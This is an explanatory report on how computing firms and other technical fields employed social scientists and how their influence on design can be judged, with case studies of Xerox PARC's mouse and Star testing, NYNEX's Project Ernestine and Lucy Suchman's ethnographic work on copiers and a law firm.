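# How technical fields absorbed social scientists: human-computer interaction, genomics, user research and AI alignment

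## What counts as absorbing social scientists, and how would their influence show?

Since the 1970s several technical fields have hired social scientists, or paid for their research, in the hope of building better or safer technology. Computer companies hired psychologists and anthropologists to study the people who used their machines. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA from 1990 to 2003, reserved part of its budget for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics. Technology companies later built user research departments, which study customers to inform products. The newest employers are artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called on psychologists, economists and others to join the field. Mohammad, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop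 their models*, reported that a growing number of AI laboratories were recruiting philosophers too.

It is much easier to establish that a laboratory hired a social scientist than to establish what she changed there. An early example dates from the summer of 1976, when Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist who managed research on office systems at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), gave a summer contract to Eleanor Wynn, a graduate student in linguistic anthropology. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman recounts in *Consuming Anthropology*, an essay that draws on her twenty years at PARC, that Rulifson was unhappy with the models of office work that consulting firms supplied to Xerox. Word processors had caused trouble in offices, and Rulifson suspected that their designers had considered only one user at one machine and not how people in an office work together.

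To say that an anthropologist shaped the technology at Xerox, we would have to compare what the company built with what it would have built without her, which we can't observe. The engineers might listen to her with interest and still build the machine they had always planned. If the machine did change, the reason might be that a large customer had complained in the same month.

### The terms

In this report, a social scientist is a researcher trained to study people or institutions: a psychologist, anthropologist, sociologist, economist or political scientist. The boundary is partly a convention, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* draws it in roughly the same place, treating neuroscience and law as neighbouring fields. This definition excludes the philosophers now joining AI laboratories and the ethicists and lawyers funded by the genome project. Ethnography, the method most closely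 tied to anthropology, involves observing people in their own setting over a long period and explaining what they do there.

A technical decision is a choice about what to build, how to build it, or whether and when to release it. A social scientist's influence is the difference between the technical decision a team made and the one it would have made without the social scientist's work. An alignment team works on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on checking that they do.

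Embedding means placing a social scientist inside a technical team or laboratory for a sustained period, as opposed to funding or consulting one outside it. Other writers use the word more narrowly. Kneale, Stansfield and colleagues (2024), in *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings*, mapped 229 evaluations of such placements and found 108 different names for the role. They required a tie to a university or other research organisation and excluded permanent staff. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement*, a review of the practice in health care, also included dual affiliation in its definition, but admitted five articles that never discussed it. Kneale and colleagues' survey, the largest on embedding, therefore does not cover long-term employees, who are central to the history of computing. It does include seven studies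 of placements in which the researcher tried and failed to become part of the host organisation, so a formal placement does not guarantee integration.

### Four arrangements

Organisations have brought social scientists and engineers together in four main ways.

- An employee in a technical group draws her salary from the organisation whose technology she studies, and works beside the people who build it.
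- A partner in a joint project keeps a post elsewhere, usually at a university, and shares a defined piece of work with engineers.
- An outside grantee receives money from a set-aside, a fixed share of a technical project's budget reserved for studying its effects on society.
- A member of an advisory body reads plans and gives opinions at meetings, but does no research with the team.

The employee is embedded. The partner may be, if she spends long enough in the laboratory. Grantees and advisers are not.

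The arrangements differ in what the researcher can see and how freely she can speak. An employee may hear of a decision while it is still open, but her manager can end her project or keep her report inside the company. A grantee can publish an unwelcome result but may not learn of the decision it concerns until the product is on sale. Suchman chose the word "embedding" because it recalls the reporter who travels with an army, who has close access but doubtful freedom to criticise. She adds that the comparison flatters the corporate anthropologist, since the army does not usually employ the reporter. Suchman considers the researcher's employer "perhaps the critical question", while writers who praise collaboration between disciplines tend to treat it as a side issue.

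### Five levels of influence

Scholars of public policy have long asked a similar question about when governments use research. The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) distinguishes several kinds of use. Use is instrumental when a finding goes directly into a decision, and conceptual when it changes how people think about a problem. It is tactical when someone cites the finding to win an argument, imposed when a rule requires officials to apply evidence, and symbolic when an organisation collects research with no intention of taking it seriously. These categories describe what people do with a finding, but for technology it also helps to have a scale for how much changes as a result.

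An invented example can illustrate each level of the scale. A company is writing software for hospital nurses to record the drugs they give. An anthropologist on its staff spends three months on a ward and finds that nurses jot doses on a sheet of paper and enter them together at the end of the round, because logging in beside every patient takes too long. The designers assume that nurses record each dose at the bedside, and they plan for the software to stamp each dose with the time of entry and sound an alarm when a dose looks late.

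1. The team hears the finding. Engineers attend her talk and could repeat its main point a month later. The software stays as it was.
2. The finding changes the team's vocabulary. Specifications that used to mention "late doses" now distinguish the time a nurse gave a drug from the time she entered it.
3. The finding changes a detail. The screen gains a second box, in which the nurse can put the true time.
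4. The finding changes a decision. Managers had settled on selling the software with the alarm, and the sales staff wanted it; the managers take it out.
5. The finding changes what the company attempts, or it can stop a release. Managers give up on bedside recording and pay for a different product. Alternatively, they adopt a rule that no version goes to a hospital until someone has watched a full drug round with it, and the anthropologist uses the rule to hold a version back.

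Under the strict definition, influence begins with a changed detail, such as the second box on the screen. Even a detail is a technical decision, though often one small enough for an engineer to make without asking anybody. Hearing and vocabulary belong on the scale because they may affect later decisions. The policy scholar Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, thought social research usually reached government in this indirect way. She wrote that single studies did sometimes affect decisions directly, but mostly "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". More often, concepts and general perspectives gradually entered officials' thinking over years. Weiss called this process enlightenment, and warned that it spread wrong generalisations as well as sound ones. If engineering resembles government in this respect, the record should show many altered details,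 some slow shifts in vocabulary, and few large decisions that anyone can tie to a particular study.

*Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) gives a rough measure of how often research climbs a scale of this kind. It uses a 1998 survey of Canadian university social scientists, which received 1,229 usable replies. The ladder's six rungs run from sending results to practitioners, through practitioners reading them, citing them, trying to adopt them and letting them affect a choice, to practical application. Some 29 per cent of the scholars did not reach the bottom rung, and 33 per cent reached the top. The second figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the scholars graded themselves and could pass a rung by answering "sometimes".

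Researchers who judged their intended users to be receptive were more likely to climb each of the first five rungs of the ladder. Personal contacts and committee work helped only on the bottom two, and a deliberate focus on users' needs made no significant difference on any rung. The survey covered professors, not employees of technical companies, so its findings should be applied here with caution, but they give a reason to examine the host organisation as closely as the quality of the research.

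### Why influence is hard to measure

The main difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the social scientist. If the company in the example drops its alarm, the anthropologist may have persuaded it, but two hospitals may also have already refused to buy. Evaluators of research in other fields constantly face the same problem. *The impact of HIV and AIDS research*, a case study from Swaziland, set out to trace one publication's effects on policy. It concluded that isolating those effects would be costly and difficult, and claimed only that the publication had contributed to change. Tracing effects forward in this way makes it easy to overlook other causes, because the investigator starts with one in mind. The alternative is to start from a decision and investigate what led to it. This treats the possible causes more evenly, but can miss an idea so widely absorbed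 that nobody remembers where it came from.

That last weakness matters for the scale of influence because some levels are easier to trace than others. *The feasibility of determining the impact of primary health care research projects* concluded that direct uses of a finding are easier to track than changes in ideas and attitudes. Many of the researchers questioned in the study could not separate one project's effects from those of the wider programme. A count of documented effects will therefore overrepresent direct uses, such as a second box on a screen, relative to changes in how engineers think.

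Employers have reasons to tell success stories, and these become exaggerated as people retell them. In *Anthropology as 'Brand'* (2007), Suchman recounts an exchange with a *Business Week* reporter who wanted to confirm a legend that her research had given Xerox photocopiers their green start button. The legend was nearly the reverse of the truth. Xerox had already used the green button to advertise a copier, customers had complained that the machine was too complicated, and Suchman's study argued that the button hid the work of learning to use it. The reporter thanked her and asked for "one clear example" of a product that her work had improved. Suchman saw this as erasing her contribution. But the question was fair, and an argument about how people come to understand machines is not an example of an improved product. She goes on to describe the corporate anthropologist as a kind of brand,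 who gives her employer human interest and good publicity whatever she finds.

Accounts of failure are also slanted, since they often come from people who have left. Suchman was at a university when she wrote both essays, and in *Consuming Anthropology* she argues that management fashions of the 1990s helped to close off opportunities for critical anthropology at PARC. She may well be right, but former employees who saw their own projects end have usually not seen the budget their managers were looking at, and those managers seldom publish a reply.

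Organisations also adopt findings because they suit plans already made. Weiss described research as "grist to the mill" for people who have taken their positions, and the National Research Council quotes a political scientist's judgement that officials use science more often to justify an opinion than to form one. Sometimes an organisation values having social scientists on staff, whatever they find. When a second group of anthropologists came to PARC in 1977, Rulifson told others, "The best [our chief competitor] has done is an industrial psychologist!" The Council observes that once one side argues from evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore, so even a self-serving citation can open a debate. But the adoption of a welcome finding is weak evidence of influence. The decision to drop the alarm is good evidence because the sales staff wanted to keep it. If the managers had already been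 looking for a way to save the cost of the alarm, the same decision would be almost no evidence at all.

Delay makes influence even harder to trace. Milat, Bauman and Redman (2015), in *A narrative review of research impact assessment models and methods*, cite an estimate that health research takes on average more than six years to reach reviews and textbooks and another nine to reach practice. Software moves faster than medicine, but its evaluators face the same problem that *Evaluating cancer research impact* describes. If they look too early, the effect has not happened yet, and if they wait too long, nobody can connect it to the research.

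### What evidence there is

Most of what we know comes from the researchers themselves, in memoirs, interviews and reflective papers. Milat and colleagues found that the great majority of impact studies relied on the researchers in charge or their peers, which they warn invites "gilding the lily". Only four studies had interviewed people outside universities who might have used the results. Memoirs are the best source on how an arrangement worked from day to day, such as who came to which meeting and what the engineers objected to, but they are weakest on whether a decision would have been different without the researcher. Statements against the writer's interest deserve more trust, such as a researcher's admission that nobody used her report, or a product manager's that an ethnographer forced an expensive delay.

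Formal evaluations sound more solid but often rest on the same testimony. Of the 229 that Kneale and colleagues collected, 105 were purely reflective or descriptive. Six used quasi-experimental designs, which compare groups without assigning them at random, and two were randomised trials. One trial tested a package of support, including research advisers, for health policy agencies. The other was a pilot that paired social work students with their field instructors. Neither took place in a technology company, and the collection contains no experimental evidence on whether embedding a social scientist changes what engineers build.

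Citation counts are plentiful but close to useless for judging social scientists' influence on a technical field. As *Assessing the impact of healthcare research* points out, they measure how far findings have spread, not what the findings changed. A much-cited ethnography has certainly reached other academics, but its citation count doesn't show whether any engineer changed code because of it.

Internal documents, including those that come out in court cases, are better evidence of decisions than anything written afterwards. People wrote them at the time, for colleagues, and they often record the options people were considering, which is the closest we can get to seeing what would have happened otherwise. But lawyers and leakers pick the documents that help their case, so disputes are over-represented, and informal influence, such as a researcher persuading a designer over lunch, goes unrecorded.

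A before-and-after study measures something, such as errors or sales, on either side of a change. It can be good evidence that a redesign worked, particularly if a comparison group did not get the redesign, but it cannot establish who brought the redesign about. To establish that for the ward software, a researcher would want a product plan that included the alarm and was dated before the fieldwork began, the minutes of the meeting that removed it and, ideally, the recollection of the sales manager who opposed the removal.

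## What did psychologists change in the design of computers?

Among the social scientists who went into computing, cognitive psychologists, who study how people perceive, remember and act, have the strongest claim to have changed how computers were designed. They arrived in the 1970s, as manufacturers began to design computers for managers, who, unlike typists, could refuse to use a machine they found confusing. Schirvar (2023), in *Machinery for managers*, argues that executives' use of personal computers to move clerical tasks from secretaries to managers shaped early human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers.

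Stuart Card joined Xerox PARC in 1974 after graduate study in psychology and computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked there with Thomas Moran and Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who consulted for the laboratory. In *The Mouse and the Desktop*, a chapter of interviews by the designer Bill Moggridge, Card recalls that human factors specialists at the time mostly measured designs after they were finished. He wanted a science that designers could use while they were still making the main choices, and he compares its role to that of structural engineering in architecture. The group asked Xerox to leave it alone for ten years, and Xerox agreed.

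### Fitts's law and the mouse

PARC already had the mouse when Card arrived. Bill English, his first manager there, had built the original at the Stanford Research Institute with its inventor, Douglas Engelbart, and in tests in the 1960s they had found it faster than rival devices. English wanted more comparisons. Card agreed to run them, but he disliked contests between devices because the results changed with the conditions and nobody could explain why one device won.

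In *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (1978), Card, English and Burr tested the mouse against a pressure-sensitive joystick, arrow keys, and keys that moved the cursor by character, word, line or paragraph. Their subjects were five Stanford undergraduates, one of whom they dropped for being far slower than the rest. In each trial a student pressed the space bar, reached for the device, moved the cursor to a highlighted piece of text and pressed a button to select it. The targets were 1 to 16 centimetres away and 1 to 10 characters long. The students practised for 1,200 to 1,800 trials on each device, until most had stopped improving.

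Once the cursor was moving, the mouse took 1.29 seconds on average to reach and select the target, the joystick 1.57 and the arrow keys 2.31. Students made errors on 5 per cent of trials with the mouse, 11 per cent with the joystick and 13 per cent with the arrow keys.

Card and his colleagues then explained the mouse's times with Fitts's law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts had published in 1954 to describe movements of the hand. In the version they used,

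*T* = *K*₀ + *K* log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

where *T* is the time to reach and select a target, *D* the distance to it and *S* its size. *K*₀ covers fixed costs such as adjusting the grip and pressing the button, and *K* is the extra time for each unit of difficulty. For the mouse, *K*₀ came to 1.03 seconds and *K* to 0.096. A single character 8 centimetres away therefore takes about 1.5 seconds to select, and a ten-character phrase at the same distance about 1.2. Doubling the distance to a small target adds only a tenth of a second.

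The value of *K* was the most important result for Xerox. Earlier experiments on pointing with a stylus or a finger had given values of about 0.08, so the mouse was nearly as quick as the hand. Most of the remaining delay came from coordinating eye and hand, which no manufacturer could improve. Card concluded that a competitor was unlikely to produce a much better device. He could not have shown this simply by comparing four devices. He later added that the limit applied only to wrist movements, and that a device held in the fingers might do better.

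The Computer History Museum's short biography, *Stuart Card*, calls his study "a major factor" in Xerox's commercial introduction of the mouse. By Card's account, he took the results to Xerox engineers in El Segundo, California, who were choosing a pointing device for a planned office system. They disliked the mouse because it needed a cable, separate packaging and a clear patch of desk. They kept interrupting him, and one asked why he had not tested eighty-year-old grandmothers. Card says they fell silent when he explained the theory, and he won the argument.

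This evidence is weaker than it looks. One account is Card's own, given decades later, and the other is a tribute that may well derive from it. We don't have the engineers' version. PARC's experimental computer, the Alto, already used a mouse, and the office system that Xerox sold from 1981 as the Star grew out of the Alto. Card's study probably helped win over a group of sceptical engineers, but Xerox might have adopted the mouse without him.

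A smaller episode, from work on the Star, is more persuasive. Colleagues asked Card whether a certain circuit was fast enough to track a mouse. He worked out on a napkin that it was too slow, confirmed the result with a quick video of a mocked-up task, and answered within four hours. The team replaced the circuit with a more expensive one. We again have only Card's word for this, but the team's willingness to pay more suggests that his result convinced them.

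### Predicting how long a task will take

Card, Moran and Newell extended this approach from single movements to whole tasks. They called their method GOMS, after the goals, operators, methods and selection rules that an analyst has to list. If the user's goal is to delete a file, the operators are elementary actions such as pointing and pressing a button. A method is a sequence of operators that achieves the goal, such as dragging the file to a picture of a trash can. If there are several methods, a selection rule specifies when the user picks each one. For instance, she drags the file when she can see the trash can and otherwise uses a menu.

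The keystroke-level model, the simplest in the family, needs only the sequence of actions. The analyst lists the actions, looks up the standard time for each and adds the times together. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, allows 1.1 seconds for pointing with a mouse, 0.1 for pressing or releasing its button, 0.28 for an average user's keystroke and 0.4 for moving a hand between mouse and keyboard. He applies these figures to a proposal to add a Delete command to the menus of the Apple Macintosh, where users deleted files by dragging them.

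| Dragging to the trash can | Seconds | Choosing Delete from a menu | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point to the file | 1.1 | Point to the file | 1.1 |
| Press the button | 0.1 | Click the button | 0.2 |
| Drag to the trash can | 1.1 | Point to the menu | 1.1 |
| Release the button | 0.1 | Press the button | 0.1 |
| Point back to the window | 1.1 | Move to Delete | 1.1 |
| | | Release the button | 0.1 |
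| | | Point back to the window | 1.1 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | **Total** | **4.8** |

The new menu command is slower than dragging a file to the trash can, because it requires an extra mouse movement. But if another window covers the trash can, the user has to move that window first, so dragging takes 6.3 seconds, compared with 4.8 for the menu. A keyboard shortcut would cut the time to 2.66 seconds. The sensible choice depends on how often windows hide the trash can and how often people delete files, which the designer has to find out some other way.

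These totals include only physical actions. Kieras adds 1.2 seconds for each pause to think, such as to find an icon or remember a name. He assumes that an experienced user dragging the file pauses twice, which brings the total to 5.9 seconds, and that a newcomer pauses seven times. He admits that deciding how many pauses to include is the hardest part of the method.

The Star's designers used the keystroke-level model to look for bottlenecks in proposed commands before anyone had programmed them. They also had a test group, whose work Bewley, Roberts and colleagues (1983) describe in *Human Factors Testing in the Design of Xerox's 8010 'Star' Office Workstation*. Xerox meant the machine for office professionals with very different backgrounds from the engineers, so the engineers could not rely on their own intuitions. The test group averaged six people over about three years and tested more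 than 200 subjects.

One experiment compared six schemes for selecting text with the mouse buttons. Average selection times ranged from 9.89 to 15.19 seconds. The testers used the results to devise a seventh scheme, which took 7.96 seconds, and Xerox adopted it. In another test, people who were making drawings repeatedly had trouble with a rule that one click selected the end of a line and two clicks selected the whole line. The solution needed extra function keys, but the team had already finalized the keyboard, so the designers gave existing keys new meanings during drawing. In a retest, the average time for a drawing task fell from 18 minutes to 9, though only three people tested the old version and four the new.

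This is good evidence of influence, because the designers had to work around a settled keyboard to make the change. The group did not test the most distinctive design choice in the Star, using pictures on the screen in place of typed commands. Bewley and colleagues considered that question too vague for an experiment. The product failed despite the improvements. According to *The Mouse and the Desktop*, people had told Xerox's market researchers that they would pay a high price for such a machine, but then bought the cheaper and cruder IBM PC.

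### Project Ernestine

The best-documented case of a psychological model affecting a company's decision comes from the telephone industry. New England Telephone was considering new workstations for its toll and assistance operators, who answered when a caller dialled 0 and arranged collect, calling-card and person-to-person calls. Its parent company, NYNEX, estimated that cutting one second from the average call would save $3 million a year.

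The proposed workstation looked certain to be faster because its graphical display filled the screen more quickly, frequently used keys sat closer together, and most calls needed fewer keystrokes. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) reconstruct the simple calculation behind NYNEX's hopes in *Project Ernestine*. Subtracting the time saved by fewer keystrokes and the faster display from each type of call gave an improvement of 4.1 seconds, worth $12.2 million a year. NYNEX paid for a field trial on the basis of expectations like these.

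The trial replaced 12 of about 50 workstations in a working office and ran for four months. Twenty-four operators, chosen from 54 volunteers, used the new machines. The company matched each of them with a colleague on the old equipment who had a similar speed and work schedule and did not know about the comparison. All had at least two years' experience, and they handled real customer calls. A billing database supplied the duration of one call in ten, and about 72,400 calls remained for analysis after exclusions.

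Gray and Atwood worked in NYNEX's research centre, and Bonnie John was at Carnegie Mellon University. While the trial ran, they separately built a model of each workstation, without watching any operators use the new one. They filmed experienced operators handling scripted calls on the old machines and picked one recording for each of 15 types of call. To model the new workstation, they kept the same conversations but substituted the manufacturer's procedures and its estimates of the equipment's response times.

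Operators listen, type and read at the same time, so the researchers could not simply add up the times of the separate actions. They used a variant of GOMS called CPM-GOMS, which borrows the critical path method from project management. The critical path is the chain of actions that determines when the whole task ends. If a customer needs six seconds to read out a card number and the operator needs only three seconds to type it, faster typing will not shorten the call.

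The models predicted that the new workstation would be 0.63 seconds slower per call. In the trial it was 0.65 seconds slower, or about 3 per cent, after the researchers excluded the first month, when operators were still learning, and weighted each type of call by its frequency. At the cost NYNEX assigned to each second, the new machines would have cost almost $2 million a year more to operate.

The models also showed where the new workstation lost time. It filled the whole screen sooner, but the first line, which operators needed to choose a greeting, appeared 0.57 seconds later. Operators had previously made many of the eliminated keystrokes while waiting for the caller anyway. In some calls, the new procedure moved a keystroke to the end, after everything else had finished, so it made the call longer. The designers had also moved the key that released a finished call to the right of the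 keyboard, so the right hand had to press it after finishing its other work. On the old keyboard, operators could move their left hand to the key ahead of time.

The method was less precise than the near-perfect match between 0.63 and 0.65 suggests. For individual call types, the models' estimates differed from the measured times by as much as 63 per cent, and eight of the fifteen were off by more than 20 per cent. Many of these errors cancelled in the average. Others came from unrepresentative scripts, which distorted the figures for both workstations similarly and so had little effect on the difference between them. The models still got the direction of that difference right for 12 of the 15 types.

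NYNEX decided not to buy the new workstations. We have unusually good evidence of what the company would otherwise have done, because it had paid for a trial expecting to save money. But the trial would have produced the 0.65-second figure even if nobody had built a model. Gray and colleagues argue that managers found the result so implausible that they were inclined to blame the trial. Some people argued that the operators using the new workstations would overtake their colleagues if the trial went on longer, because the gap had shrunk in some months. The models gave a better explanation, which was that the mix of calls changed from month to month and the new workstation did worse on some calls than on others. The psychologists' contribution was to persuade the company that the trial's result was right. That account comes from the researchers, two of whom were on NYNEX's payroll, but the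 company did turn down a machine it had wanted.

### Would engineers listen only to numbers?

In *The Prospects for Psychological Science in Human-Computer Interaction* (1985), Newell and Card made a general argument for the way they already worked. They argued that psychology would affect computing only if it could predict people's performance in numbers, from a specification, before a working system existed. Their slogan was that hard science drives out the soft, adapted from Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. They expected computer scientists to take over the subject if they brought calculations to design meetings while psychologists brought general advice.

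Carroll and Campbell (1986), in *Softening Up Hard Science*, replied that the programme was "unmotivated" and "severely limited". They argued that the limits were matters of principle that more research would not remove, and they wanted psychologists to prioritise working out an alternative. Other critics argued that psychology could barely supply a rigorous theory of chess or number puzzles, so it was unrealistic to demand one for software for several people to write a document together. Newell and Card defended their position in *Straightening Out Softening Up* (1987).

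The critics were right that the keystroke-level model has limits. Designers can use it only after somebody has decided what the product is for and which steps each task involves. It applies to practised users who make few mistakes. It cannot explain why newcomers fail to work out what to do, a problem Suchman studied by observing people using a Xerox copier.

Newell and Card's prediction about engineers also fits the record less well than their own successes suggest. Numbers helped a great deal when they came with a reason, but engineers also responded to evidence that was not numerical. Bewley and colleagues found that videotapes of people struggling with the Star convinced its designers more than "our dry numbers" did. At NYNEX, the managers had a figure based on tens of thousands of calls and still doubted it until they heard an explanation. That explanation came from a quantitative model,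 though, and at El Segundo, by Card's account, the theory ended the argument.

### What became of the models

Fitts's law has lasted best, and researchers still use it to compare pointing devices. When a group of HCI scholars wrote about the works that had influenced them, MacKenzie chose the mouse experiment and wrote *Reflections on Card, English, and Burr, 1978* (2008).

GOMS remained a specialist's tool. Kieras's *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* points to many successful applications, and NYNEX's researchers later used it on a proposal for directory assistance. In a 2009 trial with 26 users of two business web applications, a simplified version predicted their average times to within 10 per cent. But the method suits work that people repeat thousands of times, where an employer pays for every second. Most software companies care more about whether customers understand a product and come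 back to it. Once products moved online, companies could also compare two versions cheaply on live users, in A/B tests, and had less need for predictions.

Some recent research pursues the original aim with simulated users, which are programs that learn by trial and error to operate an interface under human limits on the speed of eyes and hands. These programs could in principle cover learning, which a table of standard times leaves out. It is less clear that product teams base decisions on them.

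Even NYNEX took up only part of what the psychologists had to offer. In their models, conversation accounted for 64 per cent of the time on the critical path and keying for only 6 per cent. Gray and colleagues therefore suggested that, while the phone rang, operators could teach callers to give their details in a quicker order, although nobody had asked how callers should talk. They present this as a design idea and report no decision on it.

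NYNEX had asked whether to buy a workstation, the engineers in El Segundo had to choose a pointing device, and the Star team had to know whether a circuit was fast enough. Each needed an answer by a certain date, and the psychologists could give it in units that the engineers or managers already used. NYNEX had priced each second of an operator's time before the modelling began, so converting 0.65 seconds into almost $2 million a year took one multiplication.

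## What did anthropologists and sociologists change at Xerox and in air traffic control?

The psychologists at PARC and NYNEX mostly answered questions that engineers or managers had already asked. Lucy Suchman, who arrived at PARC in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology, instead began by doubting that clerks followed a procedure much as a computer follows a program. Computer scientists in the office research group assumed this while writing programs to automate office procedures.

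Suchman tested this assumption on the most routine work she could find, in PARC's own accounting office. In *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions* (2000), an interview recorded in August 1999, she describes sitting with the clerks while they processed expense reports and bills. The official procedure described what a finished file should contain but included little about how to produce one. Auditors could inspect any file, so the clerks used their judgement to produce files that would look correct to an auditor. In an example from MIT Technology Review's *Field Work in the Tribal Office* (1998), a customer phones in an order and promises that the paperwork is on its way, and the clerk ships the goods before the forms are complete. Software that enforced the official order of steps would delay the goods and annoy the customer.

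The office automation researchers liked this argument. They already suspected that they had automated the easy jobs, such as payroll, and wanted to move on to programs that represented what office workers know. Suchman says her finding that office work depends on knowledge justified that plan. But she also thought that every job, from the lawyer's to the filing clerk's, mixes tedious tasks with judgement, so it made no sense to automate the clerk's job and build clever tools for the lawyer. The researchers adopted the part of her work that supported their existing plan. On the five-level scale, this is a change of vocabulary at most, and they might well have made it without her.

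### The copier and its coach

Suchman's best-known study began with a large photocopier with many features, which Xerox had launched mainly to hold a place in a part of the market that competitors were threatening. Customers found it too complicated. *Readings and Responses* (2006), Suchman's chapter looking back on the study, recounts how customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, where Xerox developed its main products, to ask PARC for help.

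Suchman and the computer scientist Austin Henderson had one of the machines, an 8200, installed at PARC and filmed their colleagues using it. In one film, Ron Kaplan, a well-known computational linguist, and Card's collaborator Allen Newell, the artificial intelligence pioneer, try for an hour to make double-sided copies while a pile of single-sided ones grows beside them, before giving up. John Seely Brown, a laboratory manager who later became PARC's director, showed the film to senior managers in 1982. According to MIT Technology Review, one executive scoffed that the two men must have come off the loading dock.

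Other researchers at PARC thought they could solve the problem with an expert system, a program that applies stored facts and rules about a subject. They connected it to a copier to replace the printed instructions and guide users. Suchman wrote her dissertation about this project, which PARC issued as a report and Cambridge University Press published as a book in 1987.

The coach rested on what AI researchers called the planning model. In this model, a person who acts has a goal, works out a sequence of steps that will achieve it, and carries them out. To understand someone else's action is to infer her plan. The designers applied the model to copying in three stages:

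1. The program found out what the user wanted, such as two-sided copies of a hundred-page paper.
2. It selected the plan for that job and displayed the steps as instructions.
3. It tracked the user's progress through the plan from changes in the copier, such as a button press or an open cover.

Suchman filmed people using the coach for the first time. They worked in pairs so that they would explain to each other what they were trying to do. Her transcripts separated the few actions that the copier detected from everything else the users did and said. An observer could have heard them wonder aloud which part the instructions meant, or seen them reach for the wrong cover, but the program received no signal until somebody pressed or moved a part that it could detect.

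Repeated instructions confused the copier's users. To copy several pages of a bound book, they had to go through the same steps for each page, so the display returned to an earlier instruction. The designers meant this as "now do the next page". But when a person repeats an instruction, it usually means the listener got it wrong, so users who had done everything correctly concluded that they had failed. It was harder for users to recover when they missed a real mistake. Sometimes a mistake left the copier in a state that was also a normal stage of some job. The program then moved on to the next instruction, which the users took as confirmation, and they discovered the mistake only later, when they could no longer tell where they had gone wrong.

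In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) quoted an account of two ways of sailing. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, has a destination but no charted course, and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. The European can easily explain how he sails by pointing to his plan, but he too has to deal with whatever the sea does, which no plan can describe in advance. Suchman concluded that all action is in this sense Trukese, "however planned or unplanned". People make plans and consult them along the way, but a plan doesn't determine what they do from moment to moment. She called this moment-to-moment behaviour situated action.

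The recordings are strong evidence against a coach that infers what people are doing from a few sensors and a fixed list of steps, but weaker evidence against planning as a theory of the mind. Suchman wrote that she did not aim to criticise the particular design, and she treated the copier as a test of the ideas behind it. However, the coach might have failed because its designers gave it so little information. With a camera and a microphone, a program built on the same model might have noticed the puzzled faces and revised its guess about the plan. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon made a broader version of this objection in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), arguing that programs which manipulate symbols can respond to changing circumstances.

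Many AI researchers took the argument seriously, partly because some of them were already making it. Philip Agre and David Chapman were working on a technical critique of planning programs, and Suchman recalls that they loved her study because it supported their critique from a different direction. When her interviewer suggested that she had destroyed the illusion, she answered that the illusion was "more robust". She thought she had interrupted a field with a lot of momentum and made people consider alternatives. Weiss called this kind of slow influence on ideas enlightenment, and nobody can say how much of the change would have happened without her study.

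### What changed on the copier

The copiers that Suchman filmed already had the green start button that her study is said to have inspired. PARC itself corrected the story in *Busting the Myth of the Giant Green Button*, published in UX Magazine.

PARC's correction introduces a new confusion by describing the planning model as the idea behind the copier's interface. PARC's researchers had actually built the model into the coach they added. This matters for judging influence, because the film of Kaplan and Newell was evidence about a product Xerox was selling, which product engineers could act on, whereas the dissertation was about an experimental program and its main audience was other researchers.

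Suchman told MIT Technology Review that the engineers in Rochester were "really sobered" when they saw the films. She presented the films as evidence of how hard the engineers' problem was, so that they would not feel accused of failure. The 8200 flashed an error code, which the user had to look up on cards attached to the machine. Later Xerox copiers displayed a picture of where the trouble was. The magazine reports that the friendlier interface helped cut the average time for clearing a paper jam from 28 minutes to less than one.

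If the films led to that display, they changed at least a valuable detail of the product, which is the third level of the scale. But many customers were complaining and competitors were doing better, so the engineers had good reason to simplify the machine even without the films. Before crediting the films, we would want to know what the engineers had planned before they saw them. The films probably made it harder to blame the customers, as the remark about the loading dock suggests some managers were doing.

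### A group that could build prototypes

Suchman became a permanent member of PARC's research staff and moved her research from the laboratory to real workplaces. With a large grant from Steelcase, the office furniture company, she and a team of researchers spent about three years at San Jose airport, studying the rooms where airlines coordinate baggage, gates and crews. In 1989, towards the end of the project, she founded a research group called Work Practice and Technology, which eventually had four anthropologists and two computer scientists.

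Suchman says the computer scientists made it possible for the group to show technologists a working system instead of general recommendations. Building things also meant that the anthropologists could no longer be vague about the awkward parts. The group took its approach from Scandinavia, where computer scientists worked with trade unions to design systems together with the people who would use them. Suchman admits that at Xerox the group played down the tradition's politics, including workplace democracy, and emphasised that it produced better designs.

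*Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes how the method worked at a large law firm. One lawyer, called M in the paper, kept a four-drawer cabinet of old contracts and agreements, which he and his colleagues reused so that they would never have to write a document from scratch. The researchers left a video camera in his office and asked him to record himself whenever he used the cabinet. They then scanned 862 documents, about a quarter of the cabinet's contents, and built a system for searching them. M had the prototype for more than two weeks. He began telling the camera his complaints and feature requests, and the researchers changed the software in response to some of them.

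They then showed clips to Xerox programmers who were developing a similar product. One clip concerned stop words, common words such as "and" and "the" that a search program ignores. Designers normally use one standard list for all English text, but at the law firm "corporation" and "agreement" were just as useless for telling documents apart. The programmers saw at once that lawyers would need to edit the list, and one of them proposed a separate list for each collection of documents. The researchers had not been interested in the exact point at which M stopped refining his search and began to look through small pictures of the pages, but the programmers noticed it. After the discussions, the programmers added or changed several features on their to-do list.

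This is a fairly clear case of a finding changing a detail, because the usual practice was a single list and the new proposal came from a programmer who had just watched the evidence. But it was still only an entry on a list of proposed features, and Blomberg and colleagues do not report that Xerox shipped any of them.

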